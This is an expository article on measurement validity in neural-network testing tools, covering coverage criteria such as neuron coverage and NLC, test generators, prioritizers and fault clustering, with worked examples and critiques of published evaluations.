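# Construct and external validity of tools for testing neural networks

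## What testing tools do and what makes their results valid

A neural network learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so nobody can find the faulty line by reading its code. Developers test it by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. Testing tools automate parts of this work. Some create inputs that make a network fail, some choose which inputs people should check first, some score how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised the network, and some inspect its internals. Researchers usually publish such a tool with a result, such as that it finds more failures than an older tool. Judging whether the result holds is a measurement problem, and most of the terms for discussing it come from psychologists who had to decide what their own tests measured.

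### How a classifier arrives at an answer

Most tools that create test inputs target image classifiers. An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through layers of neurons, small computing units. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that training has set, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The last layer produces one score for each class in the training data, say cat, dog and horse. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. For scores v₁ to vₙ, the probability of class i is

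pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is "cat", and people commonly read the 0.67 as its confidence.

Suppose the network is now given a photograph of a car and its scores are −3, −5 and −6, low for every class. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the answer is again "cat", with a probability of 0.84, which is higher than for the photograph of a cat. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the network has to assign every input to one of its classes, and, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out, there is no "none of the above". A network accepts any input with the right dimensions, whereas conventional software can reject invalid input. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and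 Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square-root function, which should raise an exception when it receives a negative number. Techniques for making a model signal "I don't know" exist, but most models in use lack them, according to Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

A network can also assign a high probability to a wrong label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random pixels, altered them at random and kept the changes that raised a network's probability for some class. With a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that look like static to people but that the network labeled as digits with at least 99.99% probability. The researchers then retrained the network with an extra class for such images, but new ones still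 fooled it, even after many repetitions of this process.

That network was small and is now old, but top probabilities are still often close to 1. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against copying, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers have tried to build classifiers that reject unknown inputs, which is called open set recognition. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this is hard because the space of unknown inputs is enormous and some of them still receive high scores. A tester therefore cannot rely on the network to reject meaningless inputs.

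### The missing answer key

A tester has to know the right output to call another one wrong. Software engineers call the source of the right answer an oracle, and the lack of such a source the oracle problem. People can label collected photographs, but this takes a lot of work. Labeling ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, took more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019, *DeepGini*). An image that a testing tool has just generated has no human-supplied label.

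Many tools make a small change to an image whose label is already known and assume that the label still applies. Riccio and Tonella found that this property, called label preservation, does not always hold.

The alternative is differential testing, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes as a pseudo-oracle. The tester gives the same input to several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of failure. If one driving network steers left where the others steer right, one of them is probably wrong, provided that the image still shows a road. But this method misses errors that all the networks share. Nguyen and colleagues found images that resembled nothing but that two networks both labeled with at least 99.99% probability, in some cases even when the networks had different architectures.

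### The kinds of testing tool

Test input generators create new inputs, usually by altering existing ones, to make a network fail. An early example is *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017). Its working example starts with a photograph of a red car that two networks both label correctly. The tool calculates how each pixel influences the outputs, then shifts the pixels step by step so that "car" becomes more probable for one network and less probable for the other, until the two disagree. It also favors changes that activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The user can add constraints, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 255. The tool found thousands of failures in 15 networks across five datasets, taking less than a second on average to find each one on a laptop. In one, a driving network correctly turned left on a picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail,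 on a slightly darker version.

Riccio and Tonella group test generators by what they alter. DeepXplore changes pixels directly, Sinvad changes the compressed code from which a second network generates an image, and DeepJanus changes the control points of a vector drawing of a digit. Small pixel changes keep the result close to the starting image and leave much of the input space untested. A generator that changes compressed codes can produce images that differ much more from the starting image, but the original label is then more likely to no longer apply.

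Test prioritizers order unlabeled inputs so that people first check those most likely to expose failures. DeepGini, by Feng and colleagues, scores each input as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities and puts the highest scores first. An input with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, so it is checked before one with 0.9 and 0.1, which scores 0.18. The calculation needs only the network's output, and the amount of computation depends only on the number of classes, as the replication study *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) observes. The method assumes that networks err where their probabilities are spread out, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99999 scores about 0.00002 and goes to the end of the queue.

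A coverage criterion measures how much of a network's internal behavior a set of tests has exercised. The first one for neural networks, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers in this area and identifies the underlying assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a network's behavior.

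Mutation tools deliberately introduce faults. DeepMutation, one of the tools that *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes, can alter a trained network without retraining it. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and a test suite "kills" a mutant if it distinguishes the mutant from the original. The suite's score is the share of mutants it kills.

Researchers use internal inspection tools to look for parts of a network that explain what it does. In language models, they have identified mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers the evidence for anything as broad as reasoning to be fragmentary.

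Each tool's output is a proxy for something that nobody observes directly. The DeepGini score is a proxy for the chance of an error, coverage for test thoroughness, and the share of killed mutants for the ability to catch real faults.

### Where the four kinds of validity come from

Psychologists have the same difficulty when they test for anxiety or intelligence. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test, and introduced the term construct validity. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute that researchers assume exists and expect to be reflected in test performance. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

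Their main example is a "test X" whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This number is enough to describe how well test X predicts sweating. But showing that test X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence than any single correlation can provide, because the test might just as well measure academic ambition. Test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence that it doesn't measure ambition.

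A measure doesn't have to be perfect at the start. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch, and people came to trust it over touch. Another measure could in principle replace human judgment of test images in the same way, but it would first have to prove more consistent than that judgment.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is weak or no agreement with measures of different things. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. In the paper's invented example, measures of the same trait by two different methods correlate at 0.57. Measures of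 two different traits correlate at 0.51 when the method is the same and only 0.22 when the methods differ. The shared method produces this difference, so it is not evidence about the traits.

A test of "social intelligence" failed this comparison. Three parts of the test had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness. These correlations provided no evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability.

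If a coverage criterion measures thoroughness, test suites with higher coverage should also do better on an independent measure, such as the number of known faults they expose. That would be convergent evidence. Coverage should also not simply track the number of images in the suite, since a criterion that does so gives the same information as counting the images but takes more computation.

Internal and external validity come from a separate line of work on the design of experiments. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who later wrote with Fiske, introduced the distinction in 1957. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley applied it to research on teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment, and they considered it the minimum needed to interpret the results. External validity concerns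 the populations, settings and measurements to which the effect extends. They listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. Several have counterparts in tool evaluations. Observers may change their standards partway through, as tired assessors (people who judge test images) might. The groups may also differ at the start, as when one tool receives easier starting images.

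Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four categories in 1979 by adding construct validity and conclusion validity. Conclusion validity is the degree to which the statistics justify saying that a difference or relation exists. Software engineers adopted the four categories, mainly through a handbook on experimentation by Wohlin and colleagues. Studies as different as *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) and *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) classify their weaknesses under these headings.

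Researchers have adopted the headings for types of validity more widely than the ideas behind them. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) split the passages on construct validity from 83 journal articles on experiments with people into 310 segments. Three-fifths of the segments dealt with something else, most often internal validity. Of the 36 articles that defined the term, 24 did not keep to their own definition.

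*Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 reviewers and editors and found that many equate external validity with realism. But a study inside one company can be realistic even if its findings hold nowhere else. The respondents also disagreed on how to balance internal against external validity. The two conflict because tightly controlling a study of one network makes causes easier to isolate, but makes the findings harder to generalize than if the study had covered a variety of networks.

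### Taking one claim apart

Suppose someone claims that tool A finds more faults than tool B. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each tool runs for an hour on the same network, and people then examine the output.

| What the evaluator counts | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the network's answer differs from the starting image's label | 1,000 | 600 |
| Of these, images that people recognize as belonging to the task | 700 | 570 |
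| Of these, images that still deserve the starting image's label | 500 | 540 |
| Separate causes behind the remaining failures | 20 | 45 |

Tool A does much better than tool B in the first row, but finds fewer than half as many faults in the last. An evaluator who stopped at the first row would therefore rank the tools in the opposite order from one who continued to the last.

The claim requires, first, that "faults" has a definite meaning. A failure is a wrong output and a fault is its cause, and the number of failures can differ widely from the number of faults. Pei and colleagues warn that a tool that only maximizes disagreements may find many manifestations of the same root cause. In a conventional program, the fault is a piece of code that someone can repair. A network has no such piece, so it is debatable what a count of its faults measures.

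Freiesleben distinguishes three accounts of construct validity that would give different answers here. Borsboom's causal account is demanding because it requires that the fault exist in the network and produce the failures. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the score. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other measures, so a group of failures could count as one fault if, for example, retraining on a few of them removes the rest. This last account is the most practical for evaluating tools, because an evaluator can check such relations without first deciding what a fault is.

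Second, the inputs must be valid. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the network's task. A photograph of a car, however sharp, is not a valid input for an animal classifier. The expected label must also be correct. If a generator turns a 3 into a clear 8 and the network classifies it as an 8, the input is valid and the network is right, but a tool that kept the old label would record a failure.

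The difference must also come from the tools and not from chance or unequal treatment. Unequal treatment threatens internal validity, so both tools need the same time, starting images and hardware. Chance matters because many generators make random choices. Another seed, the number that starts a random process, might have given tool A 700 images instead of 1,000. One run per tool cannot show how much the count varies from run to run.

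Finally, the claim does not name a particular network, so it must also hold for other subjects, where a subject is one trained network paired with one dataset. Evaluating the random-pixel method of Nguyen and colleagues on digits alone would have badly overstated its power. The method fooled the digit network within 50 rounds. Against a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the median probability was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%.

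An evaluator has to meet these requirements in order, first deciding what the score means and which faults to count, then checking the inputs and how far the people judging them agree. Repeated runs come next, followed by other architectures and datasets, and finally simulators and real systems. The order matters because later steps can't correct mistakes in earlier ones. A significance test on counts of unrecognizable images, for example, can be precise but fail to measure relevant faults, and running the experiment on ten more networks repeats the error. Tools that explain a network's internals need the same checks, and they are harder to evaluate because an explanation can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

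## Does neuron coverage measure how well a network has been tested?

Coverage rises when a test suite adds inputs unlike its earlier ones, and it rises almost as much when the network handles those inputs correctly as when it gets them wrong. Testers take a high coverage score to mean that the suite has exercised the network thoroughly, but the evidence supports a weaker interpretation.

### The analogy with code coverage

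In conventional software, statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during testing. It is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in a statement it never runs. High coverage also makes people more confident in the results, since the tests have followed more paths through the code (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Bagherzadeh, 2021, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*).

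Statement coverage reveals little about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons instead, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the equivalent of statement coverage. For a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

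The analogy works best if each neuron detects one feature, such as a guardrail at the edge of a road. If no test activates the guardrail neuron, the suite probably contains no guardrails and so doesn't test how the network handles them. Neuron coverage can also show gaps in standard datasets. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks that Pei and colleagues tried.

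### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron ever exceeded the threshold. k-multisection coverage is more detailed. The tester finds each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

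Two related criteria measure neuron outputs outside the training range. Boundary coverage counts outputs below the lowest or above the highest training value, and strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that exceed their highest training value on at least one test.

The following invented example has four neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 1, and k = 5.

| Neuron | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Sections reached |
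|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 2 |

For the same three tests, neuron coverage is 75% (3 out of 4 neurons) with a threshold of 0.5 and 50% with a threshold of 0.8. k-multisection coverage is 35% (7 out of 20 sections), and strong activation coverage is 25%, because only neuron D exceeds its training range.

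Surprise coverage depends on how unusual each test is compared with the training data. The tester records the outputs of all neurons in one layer for every training input and then compares each test with these records. One version estimates how densely the training records lie around the test and takes the negative logarithm of this density as the surprise value. A second version uses distances:

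surprise = (distance from the test to the nearest training record of the same class) / (distance from that record to the nearest record of another class)

The tester then divides the range of surprise values into sections. Surprise coverage is the share of sections that contain at least one test. If the range is 0 to 10 and there are five equal sections, tests with surprise values of 0.5, 1.2 and 7 fall into two of them, so coverage is 40%.

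### The reasons behind NLC

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron below the threshold can still influence the prediction, unlike a program statement that doesn't run, which has no effect on the result. The activations of neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, so counting neurons one by one misses much of what the layer does.

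They also object to thresholds and similar settings because users have little guidance on how to choose them and the results depend heavily on the choice. With a threshold of 0.25, CIFAR-10 test images added almost nothing to the neuron coverage the training data had already reached. Another criterion records the neurons with the highest outputs in each layer, and at one of its settings every test image counted as a new pattern.

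Yuan and colleagues therefore set eight requirements. A criterion should describe continuous outputs, the correlations between neurons, how a layer's outputs are distributed and where they are dense or sparse. It should also be able to use training data, run as fast matrix calculations, update cheaply when new tests arrive and need no settings. They designed NLC, short for Neural Coverage, to meet all eight. It uses covariances:

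cov(i, j) = average of (output of i − mean output of i) × (output of j − mean output of j)

The covariance is positive if two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m covariances and divides by m². The score for the network is the sum over its layers:

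NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.5, it contributes (4 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 2. Tests that make the outputs vary more widely produce a higher score.

### Properties that a coverage score needs

An evaluator can check a coverage criterion without running experiments, by asking whether its formula behaves as a measure of coverage should. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) did this for NLC in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that a coverage score should never fall when a test is added (monotonicity), should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known upper bound so that testers can tell how much is left to cover. Neuron coverage has all three properties. Once a test activates a neuron, that neuron counts as covered regardless of later tests, and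 the score cannot exceed 100%.

NLC has none of them. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The score falls by more than a third even though no tests were removed and the new ones might be interesting borderline cases. For a single neuron, the score falls whenever a new output lies within about one standard deviation of the mean, so ordinary inputs are the most likely to lower it.

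Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises. They reason that when variance stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behavior. But this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and adding +5 and −5 doesn't change it. If the same four tests are run with +5 and −5 first, the score is 25 after those two and 62.5 after all four.

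To find out how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets 20 times and calculated NLC for three image classifiers each time. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. Someone who compares two suites on ImageNet after a single run of each could therefore mistake an effect of order for a difference in quality. Averaging over many shuffles would largely solve this, since the averages over 20 runs were stable, but it would require more computation.

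The missing upper bound is harder to fix. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary test images raised NLC by about 1 for one network on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20,000 for another on ImageNet. Neither number shows whether the testing was sufficient. Yuan and colleagues suggest that developers aim for the highest score possible, but that gives them no way to know when to stop. Percentages have a related weakness, because nobody knows how many of a network's neurons realistic inputs could activate. Full coverage is rarely practical in conventional software either, but its developers can inspect an uncovered statement and decide whether it matters.

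NLC also adds up the layers' contributions, which lets one layer dominate the score. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the score in every network and dataset they tried, so the score barely reflects the other layers. Some researchers might accept this emphasis because deeper layers represent more abstract features, but Yuan and colleagues intended NLC to capture all layers. A layer's contribution also depends on the size of its outputs, which can be arbitrary. In many networks, neurons pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Someone could double all the outputs of one layer in such a network and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them. The network would still give the same answer to every input, but the layer's contribution to NLC would quadruple.

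The sum also doesn't show which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give the example of three neurons that each have a variance of 4. In one case, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 is independent of both. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant instead, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. But the determinant takes longer to calculate, drops to zero if any neuron never varies, and doesn't fix the order effect or the missing bound.

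### Rankings of test suites as a standard

A formula with sound properties could still measure the wrong thing, so a criterion also needs to be checked against an independent standard. Nobody knows the true coverage of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues built three suites whose ranking by diversity they considered obvious and checked which criteria reproduced it. The most diverse suite was the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the other two, they chose 100 of these images at random and added random noise to make 10,000 variants for one suite and 100,000 for the other. The table gives the increases in coverage over the training data for one network, with a threshold of 0.75 for neuron coverage.

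| Test suite | Increase in neuron coverage (percentage points) | Increase in NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real images | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy variants of 100 images | 4.54 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy variants of 100 images | 2.52 | 0.05 |

NLC ranked the suites in the expected order, while neuron coverage was highest for the largest suite. Most of the older criteria behaved like neuron coverage, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that these criteria reflect the number of inputs more than their diversity.

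Kim and colleagues dispute the ranking itself. Two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different outputs inside a network, so which suite is more diverse depends on the measure of diversity. They compared suites by the average distribution of neuron outputs, using a divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical. Noisy variants of 100 images from different clusters had a divergence of only 0.00008 from the full test set. For variants of 100 images from a single cluster, it was 0.0114, more than 140 times as large. This result has limits too, because averages can agree even when the images vary little, and a person would still see the same 100 scenes repeatedly. But it shows that the ranking is not obvious enough to serve as a ground truth.

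Diversity also differs from coverage, because a suite of only strange cases may be diverse and still leave most ordinary inputs untested. The same objection applies to a second ranking. Yuan and colleagues assumed that adversarial inputs, altered slightly to make the network fail, should produce higher coverage than ordinary test images because they reveal more failures. But in conventional software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers far less code than a large suite in which every test passes.

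A third ranking placed ordinary test images above images with adversarial alterations that had not changed the network's answer. Kim and colleagues checked it with 101 mutants, copies of a network with planted faults. The ordinary images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result contradicts the assumption that they are clearly worse.

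Kim and colleagues instead recommend a series of test suites, each adding new tests to the previous one. Adding tests cannot make a suite weaker, so evaluators know how the suites rank and can compare how strongly different criteria respond to the added tests. They also recommend checking coverage against real or planted faults, which requires deciding what counts as a fault.

### Correlation with failures

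A 2020 paper by Harel-Canada and colleagues was an early challenge to the assumption that test suites with higher neuron coverage expose more failures. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada's team found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in the experiments that had supported coverage criteria. Researchers had added adversarial inputs to an equal number of ordinary inputs and observed that coverage rose, but this had also doubled the size of the suite. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

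They then kept the suite size constant at 1,000 inputs. For each of 29 combinations of nine subjects and the methods of generating adversarial inputs, they created 500 suites with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This correlation compares two rank orders and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was significantly negative in 13 of the 29 combinations and reached 0.4, the lower limit for a moderate correlation, in only one. Strong activation coverage did best among the five criteria that count neurons or their outputs, with five combinations above this limit.

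Density-based surprise coverage did better, with moderate or stronger correlations for five of the nine subjects, but the result depended on the upper limit set for surprise values. On MNIST, the correlation was above 0.9 when the limit was high enough to include all the tests. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the highest tenth of the values, the correlation fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. This is probably because many adversarial inputs have very high surprise values, so the lower limit excluded them. Testers have no rule for choosing the limit, so they can't know which result to expect on a new subject.

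A negative correlation in this experiment contradicts the claim that coverage tracks a suite's ability to reveal failures, which researchers had used the earlier experiments to support. It doesn't prove that coverage fails to measure thoroughness. As the share of adversarial inputs grows, the share of ordinary ones shrinks, and by the argument of Kim and colleagues, coverage might well fall even under a good criterion.

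Chen and colleagues also created suites of only ordinary inputs, and for these no criterion correlated even moderately with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random samples of 1,000 inputs from the same dataset have similar error rates. If a network is wrong on 35% of ImageNet images, the rates in such samples typically differ from 35% by only about 1.5 percentage points, which leaves little variation for coverage to correlate with. A fairer test would use suites deliberately built to contain different numbers of errors on ordinary inputs. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

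### Errors or mere novelty

An adversarial input differs from an ordinary one in that someone has altered it and the network gets it wrong. To separate the effects of these two differences, an evaluator needs similarly altered inputs that the network still gets right. Yuan and colleagues tried this with 1,000 images. On one network, alterations that left all the network's answers unchanged raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points, while all 10,000 unaltered test images together did not raise it at all. Since there were no new errors, the increase came from the alterations.

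*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The researchers tested seven criteria, including neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and two versions of NLC, on six models released between 2018 and 2023. The models were BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama and T5, with up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, recognizing equivalent questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translating and summarizing.

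Applying these criteria to language models requires deciding what counts as a neuron's output, because each neuron in a transformer produces a separate output for every token (a word or part of a word). Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's outputs over all tokens, which gives a stable value for each text but can hide high outputs on only a few tokens. If a neuron produces 0.9 for one token and 0 for the other 19, its average is 0.045, and it counts as inactive at every threshold they used.

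For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 noisy versions, whose small changes left the model's answer the same, or 5,000 adversarial versions, whose small changes made it wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question had no effect on the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. Both kinds of text raised coverage by similar amounts. In models such as Llama, noisy texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and adversarial texts by 22.1. Averaged over all criteria and models, adversarial texts added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy texts, according to the abstract and the main finding, or 0.28% according to the totals in the results section.

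Many of these differences were statistically significant across five repeated samples, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are too small to help a tester recognize a suite that reveals errors. Causality-aware coverage, which estimates how many of the connections between neurons the tests reveal, may be an exception. In the Llama group, it rose by 0.6 percentage points with adversarial texts and 0.1 with noisy ones, but its values are so low overall that this difference hardly affects the average.

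The criteria did better at recognizing diversity. Ren and colleagues compared original texts with noisy variants of a small subset, and coverage ranked the suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, each being one criterion at one setting on one model. A random ordering of three suites would be correct about one time in six. But Kim and colleagues dispute this type of ranking, so it is unclear what the 26 successes show.

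The results for class balance are more convincing. The suites contained 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, or 2,500 texts from each of two classes. Coverage increased in this order in 30 of 33 configurations. Part of the order is almost guaranteed, because a larger suite that includes the smaller one can't have lower coverage under a monotonic criterion. The informative comparison is between the two suites of 5,000, where most criteria gave higher coverage for two classes than for one. This could help someone choose a varied set of texts to label, but coverage would not show whether the model gets those texts wrong.

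### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

A criterion that measures novelty could still be useful for choosing which altered inputs to keep and alter further. Yuan and colleagues altered images repeatedly and kept those that raised coverage. Using NLC led to a higher rate of errors than random changes or any other criterion they tried, and Kim and colleagues consider this part of the work on NLC well designed. Coverage-driven methods may also find failures that other methods miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that retraining with gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input to cause an error, doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover.

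For language models, the gains were modest. For the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts with each strategy and counted how many changed the model's answer.

| Strategy | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
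| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Combining the three criteria raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract gives the same figure, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match the counts. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts. Two runs with random changes would typically differ by about 50 texts by chance, so this result isn't evidence that neuron coverage helps.

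The strategies had equal numbers of texts but not equal time. Guidance by all three criteria took about 265 seconds, and Ren and colleagues don't report a time for random changes. A generator that makes random changes doesn't have to calculate coverage, so it could produce more texts in the same time. It is therefore still unclear whether guidance finds more failures per hour.

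## Choosing the faults a tool is judged against

Researchers have to evaluate coverage criteria and test generators against known faults, but they use "fault" for at least four things. A tool can do well on one kind and badly on another.

| What "fault" refers to | Example | What researchers often judge against it |
|---|---|---|
| A misclassified input | One photograph of a cat that the network labels "dog" | Test input generators and test prioritizers |
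| A group of failures with one cause | All the 4s with closed tops that a network reads as 9s | Methods for selecting varied tests |
| A developer's mistake | An unsuitable setting in the training program, or wrong labels in the training data | Tools that locate or repair mistakes |
| A planted fault | Deleting 10% of the training data on purpose | Test suites and coverage criteria |

Developers' mistakes and a network's failures don't match one to one. A network can fail even if nobody made a mistake. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary digit classifier 200 times, and on average it misclassified about 85 of 10,000 test images. One mistake can also cause several kinds of failure. If a developer stops training too early, the network may confuse many pairs of digits, and someone who groups the failures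 will count several faults even though only one setting needs correcting.

### Near-copies and clusters

One tool can find more failures than another but fewer weaknesses, even if people accept every test image as valid. Suppose a network reads a 7 with a crossbar as a 2. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so tool A can make 784 copies of this 7, each with the brightness of a different pixel changed. The network will probably misread nearly all of them, say 770, but these failures all come from the same weakness. Tool B submits 784 unrelated digits and finds 40 failures from three weaknesses: 25 closed 4s read as 9s, 10 slanted 1s read as 7s and 5 7s with a crossbar read as 2s.

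Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore count clusters of similar failures instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect all the misclassified ones.
2. Use VGG-16, a separate image classifier, to describe each image with 512 numbers, and add the correct label and the network's wrong answer.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions.
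4. Search for dense regions. Each region is a cluster and counts as one fault, and images outside all regions are noise.

Counting each cluster of failures as one fault, instead of counting every failure, can reverse a comparison between two networks. One MNIST network had 9,270 failures in 85 clusters, while a CIFAR-10 network had 2,880 failures in 187 clusters.

The number of clusters depends on settings, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several configurations and kept those with the most compact and best separated clusters. The images in a cluster are therefore similar, but similar images can fail for different reasons. Adding the labels also pushes apart failures that may share a cause, such as blurred images from different classes. The researchers discard failures that fit no cluster, so they don't count a rare failure unlike any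 other, although a tester might find it the most interesting. The method also needs many failures. This MNIST network had enough because it was only 87.85% accurate, but a good digit classifier has about 85 test failures, too few to form 85 clusters.

To check whether the failures in a cluster share a cause, the researchers took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. The original network had misclassified every image in the clusters. After retraining, one network's accuracy averaged 66.64% on the held-out images, compared with 27.74% on the other clusters, and the second network gave similar results. This is good evidence that clusters capture something about why the network fails. But retraining alone changes which images a network gets wrong,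 so part of both increases may be unrelated to the added images. Comparing the clusters with simpler groups, such as all the cats the network classified as dogs, would also show whether the benefit of clustering justifies the extra effort.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues call their method an approximation and conclude only that failures in a cluster tend to share a fault. Later papers are less careful. *DeepGD* (2023), on test selection, and *TEASMA* (2023), on judging whether a test suite is adequate, both treat the shared fault as established, and *CAFD* (2026) still counts faults this way.

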